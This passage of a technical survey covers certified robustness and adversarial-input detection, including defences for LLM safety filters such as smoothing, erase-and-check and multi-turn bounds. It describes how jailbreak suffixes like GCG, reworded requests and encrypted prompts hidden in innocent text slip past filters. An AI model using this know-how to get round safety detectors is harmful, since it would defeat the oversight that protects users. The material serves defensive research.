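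A certificate is a proof that no change in the perturbation set can alter the result for a given input, so it doesn't depend on how well anyone searches for attacks. The true share of robust inputs lies between the share that a certificate covers and the share that survives known attacks.

Exact methods either find an adversarial input within the bound or prove that none exists. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 units. Larger networks need conservative methods, which sometimes fail to certify a robust input, so a missing certificate is not evidence that an attack exists.

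A deployed system receives x + δ rather than x, but a certificate for x + δ can also cover x. If no change of size up to ε alters the answer for x + δ, and δ is no larger than ε, then x would get the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a system both labels correctly and can certify.

### Passing a range through the network

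Interval bound propagation replaces each input and activation in a network with a range. For example, a unit might compute relu(2a − b), where relu turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If the attacker can set a anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and b anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the smallest possible output is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and the largest is 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. The output must therefore lie in [1.2, 1.8], and the next layer takes that range as its input.

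For any weighted sum, the midpoint of the output range is the weighted sum of the input midpoints. The range's half-width is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. In this example, the midpoint is 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3.

The last layer produces a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change can alter the label.

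The ranges are always valid, but they get looser from layer to layer because the method doesn't track how the numbers depend on each other. For example, if one layer computes u = a + b and v = a − b from the same inputs, then u lies in [1.3, 1.7] and v in [0.3, 0.7]. If the next layer computes u − v, the method gives [0.6, 1.4], as though the attacker could choose u and v separately. But u − v equals 2b, which lies in [0.8, 1.2], so the computed range is twice as wide as it should be. If this doubling happened ten times, the final range would be about a thousand times too wide.

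*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT, a smaller predecessor of large language models, because the bounds grow exponentially with the model's depth.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) used a method based on random noise to certify 76.45% of film reviews against word substitutions.

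### Every choice of synonyms at once

Interval bounds work much better on small networks trained with the bounds in mind. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* tested this on film reviews, using the synonym sets described earlier, which gave the median review 10³¹ possible versions.

The method draws the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word and all its substitutes. If two interchangeable words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box runs from 0 to 1 in both dimensions, so it also contains (1, 1), which may not be the vector of any word. The method can issue a certificate only if the network gives the right answer there too. The researchers reduced this extra space by letting the network learn to transform the word vectors so that substitutes fit in a smaller box. Without that step, certified accuracy never rose above 52.2% on their development data.

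During training, they minimised the upper limit on the loss over the whole box, starting with small boxes and gradually enlarging them. The table gives results for a convolutional network, a fairly shallow design, on 1,000 film reviews:

| Training method | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

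The network in the last row withstands every allowed substitution on between 74.2% and 75.0% of reviews. For the network in the middle row, that share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours. The guarantee came with a drop in accuracy on unaltered reviews, from 89% to 81%.

Giving all interchangeable words the same vector would be simpler, and substitutions would then have no effect. But when the researchers grouped words this way, chains of near-synonyms put 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

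*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* applied interval bounds to character changes as well, and its models were about as accurate on ordinary text as normally trained ones. Neither guarantee covers added words or paraphrases.

### Limiting how far a representation can move

Another approach limits how strongly a network can react to any change. Suppose that h never moves more than L times as far as its input:

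‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

The smallest L for which this holds everywhere is the network's Lipschitz constant. It leads directly to a bound on the perturbation score s(x) = ‖h(x + η) − h(x)‖. Keep η fixed and let the attacker add a δ of length at most ε. By the triangle inequality, going from h(x + δ) to h(x + δ + η) directly is no longer than going by way of h(x) and h(x + η):

s(x + δ) ≤ ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ + ‖h(x) − h(x + η)‖ + ‖h(x + η) − h(x + δ + η)‖

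The middle term is s(x), and each of the other two is at most Lε. Swapping the roles of x and x + δ gives the same limit in the other direction, so the attacker can raise or lower the score by at most 2Lε. With L = 5 and ε = 0.03, this limit is 0.3.

The bound also holds for an average over random choices of η. It may not hold when the defender searches for a new η for each input, because the attacker's change to the input may lead the search to a different η.

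Suppose the detector flags scores above 0.6, and no change within the limit can move a score by more than 0.3. An input that scores 1.0 will stay flagged, since its score can't fall below 0.7. This is useful if the defender always wants to stop that input. But an ordinary photograph that scores 0.2 can't rise above 0.5, so the detector will miss every attack on it within the limit, including any that fool the classifier. A perturbation detector works only if attacks move the score a lot, and a small L prevents that. The bound can guarantee that a flagged input stays flagged or prevent a false alarm, but it can't guarantee that attacks on ordinary photographs will be flagged.

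The size of η matters too. Since s(x) can never exceed L‖η‖, for any L a margin of 2Lε covers every possible score unless ‖η‖ is more than twice the attacker's limit ε.

### Why L is usually too large

An easy way to find a valid L is to multiply together the most that each layer can stretch a change. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the product is 1,024, and with ε = 0.03 this bound would allow an attacker to move the score by up to 61. The exact L is usually much lower, because consecutive layers seldom stretch the same direction most. But *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that finding the exact L is NP-hard.

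Standard transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no finite L because their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. The function x² has no finite L either, because the same small change in x changes x² more as x gets larger. If the inputs stay within a fixed range, a finite L exists, but it can be very large.

Dividing the network's output by L doesn't help. It makes the new constant 1, but it also divides the differences between ordinary and suspicious scores by L. The size of those differences relative to L is what matters.

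The alternative is to build networks that can't increase the distance between two inputs. For a long time, such networks fitted even datasets of small photographs poorly. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled the approach to a billion parameters and beat earlier methods on ImageNet and three smaller datasets, in both ordinary and certified accuracy. It uses no attention layers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models.

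Text also needs a different definition of distance. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher trained convolutional classifiers whose Lipschitz constant for this distance is at most 1. A single run of the classifier then gives the certificate, about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods.

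On AG News, 38.80% of texts were certified against one character edit and 13.93% against two. The two-edit result is worse than that of a classifier that always gives the same answer, which would be right about a quarter of the time on a test set evenly divided among the four categories, and whose answer no attack could change. These guarantees cover insertions and deletions, which the synonym boxes leave out, but they don't cover replacing a single long word, because that takes more than two edits.

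### Voting over noisy copies

In randomised smoothing, Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, run an ordinary classifier on each and return the most common label. This requires no analysis of the network. The noise test described earlier uses the same kind of noisy copies, but treats disagreement between them as a sign of attack.

Suppose the winning label gets a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below

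R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from the linear example. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and when the attacker moves the input by a distance r, the whole cloud moves with it. The defender knows only that the winning label covers a share p of the original cloud, so the proof has to hold for any classifier that would give the observed p, including the worst one.

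The most damaging arrangement puts the winning label on points that were common in the old cloud and are rare in the new one. For Gaussian noise, how much rarer a point becomes depends only on its position along the direction of the attacker's move. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. To leave a share p of the old cloud on the winning side, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the winning label's share is

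Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, the share is still at least 75% after a move of 0.3, and it could fall to 50% at 0.64.

So the flat boundary of the linear example is the worst case. Any network with the same p is at least as robust, whatever the shape of its boundary. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius.

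Smoothing also avoids the network's huge Lipschitz constant L. Measured on the scale Φ⁻¹(p), the vote share p has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the value of L, so the constant is only 2 when σ = 0.5.

### What smoothing costs

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the defender estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if every copy agrees, the largest radius the defender can certify at σ = 0.5 is about 1.9 with 100,000 copies and about 0.75 with 100.

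On ImageNet, they chose the best noise level for each radius:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. The underlying network also has to be trained on noisy images, because otherwise it classifies them poorly and p is too low to certify anything.

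Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Using the smoothed classifier with 100 copies, without computing a radius, took 0.15 seconds. In that mode, the classifier declines to answer when the vote is too close, and an attacker may be able to force this by pushing the vote towards a tie, even inside the certified radius.

The radii are small compared with the attacks in earlier sections. An L∞ change of 8/255 to a 224-by-224-pixel photograph can have an L2 length of 12.2, four times the largest radius in the table. The certificate also does not cover most shifts, crops and rotations.

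### Hiding tokens at random

Gaussian noise makes no sense for words, but a defender can hide tokens instead. Chen and colleagues analyse a detector that masks each token with probability β and averages its verdict over many masked copies. Suppose the attacker has replaced d tokens. With probability β^d, the masks hide all of them, and the copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. In the worst case, every other copy goes the attacker's way. If the average verdict on the original prompt is p, with 1 meaning harmful, the verdict on the altered prompt is at least

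p − (1 − β^d)

Suppose the average starts at p = 0.95 and the detector flags averages above 0.5. If the detector masks 90% of tokens, the average stays at 0.54 or more after five replacements, but could drop to 0.48 after six. If it masks only half the tokens, a single replacement could lower the average to 0.45. Useful guarantees therefore require the detector to classify prompts from a small fraction of their tokens.

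Replacing tokens with random ones gives a bound at least as good as masking them does. Using random replacement, Chen and colleagues certified a safety detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 token substitutions on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. When the attacker could change only a padded area at the end of the prompt, a detector based on Llama-3-8B was certified against an average of 6.41. These are among the best-supported recent results for large language models, but they are still small compared with the 20 tokens available to the attack on the seven defences.

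The first figure covers substitutions only. Adding one token at the start of a prompt shifts every other token by one place, which can count as a substitution at nearly every position. Both figures apply to the detector's verdict on the prompt. Chen and colleagues explain how one could certify the chat model's reply in the same way, but expect this to be difficult in practice.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger guarantees. They trained Llama-3-8B to judge prompts with randomly hidden tokens and took a majority vote of its judgments. They report that, with 70% of the tokens visible, this method certified 73.5% of harmful requests against any five token changes, with little loss of accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

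The proof doesn't support that figure. If an attacker changes one token, 70% of the copies will contain the changed token. A model that misclassifies every copy containing it will lose the vote 70 to 30, so a majority vote with these settings can't certify robustness to even one changed token without more information about the model.

The mistake is in how large a lead the theorem requires. Let ρ be the probability that the masks hide every changed token. The proof requires the winner's lead to exceed 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem and the algorithm use the weaker condition 1 − 2ρ. For one changed token ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't be larger than 1. With only 10% of tokens visible, the correct condition could allow up to six changes, but accuracy on MMLU is then 34.2%, compared with 68.3% when 90% are visible. Cheng and colleagues also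 measured a drop in the GCG attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result doesn't depend on the theorem, but it is evidence about a known attack, not a guarantee for every input.

Other guarantees depend on how attacks behave. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* found that the success of GCG and PAIR prompts falls roughly exponentially as SmoothLLM changes more characters, and based its bound on the measured decline. The bound applies only to attacks whose success declines in the same way. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a smoothing defence that treats the chat model as a black box, so defenders can also use it with closed models.

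### Erase-and-check

A majority vote protects every label equally, which is more than a safety detector needs. Few users want their harmless prompt to look harmful, so the guarantee only has to work in one direction. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, use this in a method called erase-and-check. To guard against suffixes of up to d tokens:

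1. A safety filter, which is any model that classifies text as harmful or harmless, checks the whole prompt.
2. The detector removes the last token and runs the filter on what remains, then removes the last two tokens, and so on up to d.
3. If the filter calls any of these versions harmful, the detector flags the prompt.

To prove the guarantee, let P be a harmful prompt that the filter labels harmful, and suppose the attacker adds a suffix of m tokens, where m is at most d. The detector checks several versions of the received prompt, including one without the last m tokens, which is exactly P. The detector flags a prompt if the filter labels any version harmful, so it flags this one. This holds whatever the suffix contains, and the defender doesn't need to know where P ends.

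If the filter is random and recognises P with some probability, the detector flags the attacked prompt with at least that probability. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unmodified harmful prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, this rate was 92% on the 520 requests in AdvBench. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 held-out requests, though with a sample of that size the true miss rate could still be around 2.5%. Without the erasing step, a 12-token GCG suffix reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

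A majority vote over the same shortened prompts would give a much weaker guarantee. Kumar and colleagues show that when the detector erases up to 20 tokens, a vote can't certify suffixes longer than 10 tokens, because the attacker could control most of the shortened prompts. Flagging the input when any one of them is judged harmful covers suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

### The cost of checking every version

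The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a received prompt of 40 tokens:

| What the attacker can add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 611 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens, anywhere | 10,701 |
| Up to 6 separate tokens, anywhere | 4,598,479 |

There are 10,701 ways to erase none, one, two or three tokens from a 40-token prompt (1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880). Kumar and colleagues tested shorter prompts, and the harmless ones averaged about 14 tokens. On these, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt to guard against one block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds to guard against six separate tokens.

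Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If every check had an independent 0.1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, 21 checks would flag 2% of harmless prompts and 10,701 would flag nearly all of them. Real errors aren't independent. Kumar and colleagues reduced false alarms by including shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the false alarm rate was about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT.

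Those rates come from questions that ChatGPT wrote, such as a request to explain supply and demand. Real prompts are harder. For example, "How do I kill a process that has stopped responding?" is harmless, but erasing its last words leaves "How do I kill a". This may partly explain why erase-and-check rejected 86% of the Chatbot Arena prompts in Hu and colleagues' test of Gradient Cuff.

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking fewer versions to save time. A random 30% of them was enough to catch more than 90% of GCG attacks. A greedy search, which repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful, caught over 94% in nine rounds. Neither method has a certificate, because the detector may never check P itself.

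The guarantee covers any added text up to the limit, fluent or not, but only if the original request is kept word for word. It no longer applies if an attacker changes one word of the request, translates it, or adds 21 tokens when the limit is 20. It also doesn't cover a harmful request that the filter wouldn't recognise on its own. A jailbreak prompt written from scratch may not contain any request that the filter would recognise, and the fluent attacks that did best against the perturbation tests mostly reword the request.

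### Guarantees over a whole conversation

Certificates for single prompts weaken quickly when an attacker can send several. If each message has at least a 95% chance of a safe outcome, whatever the conversation so far, the chance that ten messages all have safe outcomes is at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For twenty messages, the lower bound falls to about 36%.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to slow this decline. They group conversations with similar embeddings into clusters, and bound the risk of staying in a cluster separately from the risk of moving to another. If moves between clusters are rare, the combined bound is better than the one found by multiplying the worst case by itself. They also estimate how reliably a conversation keeps its distance from unsafe content from one message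 to the next.

When the attacker could edit up to five characters in each message, the lower bound on the chance that GPT-4o stayed safe in every turn was 55% for five turns and 32% for ten. Simple multiplication across turns gave 44% and 20%. For Llama 2, the lower bound was 2% after 20 turns.

Even these modest figures are closer to estimates than to certificates. The theorem needs the worst case over every safe state of a conversation and every allowed edit, but Liu and colleagues estimated its main quantities from 100 samples per cluster. They formed the clusters from 500 safe conversations, which may not include the situations an attacker would create.

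They also tested attacks in the style of Crescendo, which starts with innocent messages and gradually builds to a harmful request. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn trials and 62% of ten-turn trials, both above the bound. But these attacks can change more than five characters, which puts them outside the perturbation set, so the theorem doesn't rule out a better attack of this kind that succeeds every time.

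## Is detecting adversarial inputs easier than classifying them correctly?

In 2022, Tramèr proved that if computing time doesn't matter, a detector's advantage over a classifier is only a factor of two in the size of the change it withstands. A detector that withstands changes of up to ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2, and vice versa. The proof measures the detector's robustness by robust risk with detection, which requires the system to answer clean inputs correctly but lets it reject altered ones without knowing the right answer.

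### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector is robust on an image x up to distance ε. It labels x correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. An attacker now moves x by at most ε/2, and the new classifier receives x + δ:

1. The classifier runs the detector on x + δ and returns the detector's label if there is one.
2. If the detector rejects x + δ, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.
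3. If no such image exists, the classifier guesses.

For this x, the search in step 2 always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x + δ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image first, that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x by the triangle inequality, and the detector never accepts an image that close to x with a wrong label. The classifier's answer is therefore correct. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on clean images, since it only adds answers where the detector gave none.

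Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so that only 000 and 111 are valid words. If noise flips one or two bits, the result is an invalid word, so the receiver can detect the error. Choosing the nearest valid word corrects one flip but not two, because if 000 becomes 110, the nearest valid word is 111. In the proof, the clean image corresponds to the valid word and the attacker's perturbation to the noise.

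### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse construction is an exact form of detection by adversarial perturbation. It starts with a classifier that gives the correct label of x to x and every point within ε/2 of it. The detector runs this classifier on its input, then searches all points within ε/2 of that input for one the classifier labels differently. If there is one, the detector rejects the input. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

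The detector accepts the clean x because every point within ε/2 of x has the correct label. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ of size at most ε, and the detector accepts x + δ with a wrong label. Then every point within ε/2 of x + δ has that wrong label. The halfway point x + δ/2 is within ε/2 of both x and x + δ, so it would need both the correct label and the wrong one. That is impossible, so no such attack exists.

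In the earlier linear example, an ordinary input lies 2 units from the boundary, so an attacker can change its label by moving it just over 2 units. A detector that rejects everything within 1.9 units of the boundary still accepts this input, but the attacker must move it more than 3.9 units to get a wrong label accepted. Rejecting inputs close to a boundary is the opposite of Yu and colleagues' step-count rule.

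Tramèr states both results for any measure of distance, but this proof needs a halfway point, and text doesn't always have one. If the attacker may replace one word, the search radius is half a word, so the detector has nothing to search and rejects no inputs. The guarantee then fails. With an even number of replacements, a halfway text always exists and the proof works.

### What an exact search would reject

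The exact detector labels a clean input correctly only if the classifier correctly labels that input and everything within ε/2 of it. Its accuracy on clean inputs therefore equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2, which is very low for an ordinary network.

Measurements in *MeanSparse* (2024) show how low. The paper attacked two versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training and was 94.4% accurate on clean photographs, while the other had adversarial training and was 84.6% accurate. From these results one can work out the share of photographs that an exact detector would label correctly and also protect up to the attack limit:

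| Attack limit | Search radius | Ordinary training, with search | Adversarial training, with search | Adversarial training, no rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% | 49.1% |
| 16/255 | 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% | 12.0% |

All these figures are upper limits, because an exact search might find adversarial inputs that the attack missed. To protect the ordinary network against changes of 8/255, the detector would have to reject almost every photograph that the network classifies correctly. With adversarial training, rejection protects 20 percentage points more photographs at 8/255, but accuracy on clean photographs falls from 84.6% to 68.9%.

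A search for nearby labels can thus only extend robustness that a network already has. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports the same pattern for a practical detector. Training the classifier to be more robust improved detection without any change to the detector.

### A few steps in place of an exact search

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that the exact search for a differently labeled input within a given radius is NP-complete for ReLU networks. They also proposed running this search on every incoming input, a method they call Counter-Attack. If an attacker changes the label by moving an input less than the search radius, the search is certain to succeed, because the original input is within range.

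An attacker who can move the input further must find a point that the model mislabels, with all nearby points getting the same wrong label. Checking one candidate requires searching its whole neighborhood. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding such a point belongs to a class of problems that most theorists believe is harder than the defender's search. This is a worst-case result about networks in general, so a particular network may be much easier to attack.

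Practical detectors replace the exact search with a few steps of gradient descent or ascent. These steps may fail to reach another label even when a boundary is nearby. On small networks, the best result from seven attacks overestimated the true distance to the boundary by only 2.0% to 4.7% on average. That is encouraging for ordinary inputs, but an attacker can look for unusual inputs on which the search fails, as Tramèr and colleagues did against Yu and colleagues' detector.

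Chen, Raghuram and colleagues built and attacked a detector of this kind in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023). On CIFAR-10, the detector perturbs an image with ten gradient steps within a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, and rejects the image if the predicted label changes. They chose the radius so that the detector rejects about 5% of the clean images that the classifier gets right. Even if the detector searched within that radius exactly, the theorem's guarantee would cover only adversarial perturbations up to 2.8/255.

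The adaptive attack searched for images that had the same wrong label before and after the ten steps. With a limit of 8/255, the system withstood the attacks on 57.1% of photographs, compared with 50.0% for rejecting images on which a classifier with the same kind of training had low confidence.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the equivalence to check whether published claims were plausible. Suppose a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The theorem implies that it can be converted into a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. In 2022, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that distance. Researchers would have been very sceptical of a classifier said to reach 90%, but the equivalent claim about a detector could attract little scrutiny.

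The gap is smaller today. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the public leaderboard RobustBench as 93.6% accurate on clean photographs and 75.3% accurate at 8/255. Its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between those figures, and would be about 85% if it declines in the same proportions as the adversarially trained ResNet-18's. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports slightly higher accuracy, 76.6% at 8/255, for a network that uses randomness. A detector with 90% at 8/255 would still imply a record, but by a smaller margin than before.

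Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best one used for comparison, in most cases by a wide margin. The table gives five examples, including detectors by Miller and colleagues (2019) and Raghuram and colleagues (2021):

| Detector | Data and attack limit | Robust accuracy claimed | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
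| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Raghuram and colleagues also reported results that imply at least 74% on handwritten digits with an L2 limit of 8.9. That limit exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 8.

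Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case, though some may never have been intended as such. The selection also favoured detectors whose results were easy to convert, so 12 out of 14 isn't a failure rate for detectors in general.

Judgments about whether a detector's results are plausible can change as classifiers improve. One detector by Ma and Liu had an implied accuracy of 68% on ImageNet at 1/255, when the comparison classifier had 55%. *MeanSparse* now reports 62.1% at 4/255 for a classifier with 78.9% clean accuracy, and that classifier may well exceed 68% at 1/255. The same detector's CIFAR-10 result still looks implausible, because it implies 96% accuracy at 2/255, higher than the leading robust classifier's clean accuracy.

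A detector can pass this check and still be weak. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two detectors that passed, and Yu and colleagues' detector exceeded the comparison by only two points. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced both detection rates to zero.

The same check can be applied to newer results. Yun and colleagues measured 83.1% for an adversarially trained classifier combined with their layer-based test. If the limit was 8/255, as in their other adaptive test, this would imply a classifier with about 83% accuracy at 4/255, less an allowance for false alarms. That is close to the estimate for today's best classifier, but the network they started from was only moderately robust, which is a good reason to try stronger attacks before relying on the figure. The 57.1% that Chen and colleagues reported is much easier to believe, since even the adversarially trained ResNet-18 has 68.9%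 accuracy at 4/255.

### Certified detectors

Tramèr also compared a 2020 classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a 2021 detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, both certified on CIFAR-10. The classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% for perturbations up to 4/255 and 33% up to 8/255. The detector had 37% up to 8/255 and 32% up to 16/255. The detector was therefore certified against perturbations twice as large with nearly the same accuracy, as the theorem suggests.

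Sheikholeslami and colleagues gave the network an extra class that means "adversarial". The certificate must show that, for every allowed change to the input, either the correct class or the extra class outscores the wrong classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) extends this approach to several extra classes.

Certified classifiers have since improved. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports 41.8% certified accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255 without rejecting any inputs, which beats the 2021 detector at the same limit.

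A fast certificate also makes the reverse construction practical, because it replaces the search. The detector accepts an input only if it can certify the label within ε/2. With the 2023 classifier, this would give a certified accuracy of 41.8% at 16/255, compared with 32% for the 2021 detector. However, the system would correctly answer only about 42% of clean photographs.

### Computing time, distance and labels

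The theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector on a task where every equally robust classifier is slow. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier takes an impractical amount of computation, but the theorem doesn't show that detection is also hard on those tasks.

Tramèr doubts that this helps much with real images. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the limit seems to be data rather than computing power. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did improve robustness with larger networks and more generated training images, but they estimated that matching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ operations. The theorem's classifier uses its extra computation when classifying each input, not during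 training, and there is little evidence about how much that could help.

The proofs also require a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Stickers on an image don't meet this requirement, because a sticker in one corner followed by a sticker in another can't be described as one sticker of limited size. Edits to a prompt do meet it, so the first half of the theorem can apply to a detector that guards against a fixed number of word changes. The theorem doesn't cover jailbreak prompts written from scratch, because they have no clean original.

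*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a different hardness result for prompts, one that doesn't depend on a distance between inputs. In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful prompt and hides it in the random choices that a language model makes while writing innocent text. A filter that can't decrypt the prompt can't distinguish the text from ordinary writing, but the chat model can recover the prompt and follow it. Because the chat model was designed for the proof, the result shows that no such filter can protect every possible model, but leaves open whether filters fail on the models in use.

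Another difficulty is that a change within 8/255 can alter the correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 examine the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 photographs that fooled their best classifier. These reviewers judged that 727 no longer properly showed the original object. If people classified all the other attacked photographs correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be about 90%.

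A detector has an advantage over a classifier at the same distance because it can reject such a photograph without penalty, while the classifier has to name an object that may no longer be visible. But about 39% of the 727 led most of the people to give the same wrong answer as the classifier. To count as robust, a detector would have to reject pictures that look to most people like ordinary examples of another class.

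### When does rejection help?

Tramèr's measure doesn't account for how easily an attacker can trigger a rejection, and Chen and colleagues showed that this omission can conceal a major weakness. CCAT, an earlier system that rejects low-confidence inputs, had a robust accuracy of 75.5% on handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.4, and it rejected only 1.8% of clean digits. Yet for 99.3% of digits, it rejected some version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02. An attacker would need to change a speed-limit sign very little to make a self-driving car reject it.

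Rejecting a small change therefore also counts as a failure. If an image lies at distance D from the decision boundary and the detector searches a radius r, the detector answers correctly after any change smaller than D − r. An attacker has to move the image more than D + r to get a wrong label accepted. A larger radius stops larger attacks but also lets smaller changes trigger a rejection.

The results for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 show how this works with an attack limit of 8/255. Again, the shares are upper limits:

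| Search radius | Changes the system always answers correctly | Photographs protected up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection | up to 8/255 | 49.1% |
| 1/255 | up to 6/255 | 54.1% |
| 2/255 | up to 4/255 | 59.0% |
| 3/255 | up to 2/255 | 64.3% |
| 4/255 | none guaranteed | 68.9% |

Rejection helps with photographs whose distance from the boundary is between half the attack limit and the full limit. The attack can't move photographs farther away than that across the boundary, so they don't need it. For those closer than half the limit, a rejection radius large enough to stop the attack also makes the detector reject the clean photograph.

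How much rejection helps also depends on how heavily it is penalised. On handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues' detector did worse than a simple confidence threshold when they penalised rejecting digits with moderately large changes, because the classifier could have labelled many of those digits correctly. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved a related trade-off for two-class problems. Greater robustness worsens performance on ordinary inputs, whatever rule decides when to abstain.

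Some apparent gains come only from leaving rejected inputs out of the score. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) let a classifier skip the 2% of CIFAR-10 photographs whose labels were most uncertain, and its robust accuracy on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. That is 59.2% when the skipped photographs are counted in the total, slightly less than before. Skipping photographs is still worthwhile if a person can check them.

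Rejection can also give guarantees when there is no limit on the attacker's changes. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes Rejectron, an algorithm that receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, any of which an attacker may have replaced. It trains a classifier on the labelled examples, then looks for a second one that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It rejects the inputs where the two disagree and repeats the search. The theory bounds both the errors on the inputs it accepts and the number of unaltered inputs it rejects. Rejectron doesn't need a measure of distance between inputs, but it needs the whole batch at once, so it doesn't suit a service that must answer each photograph or prompt as it arrives.
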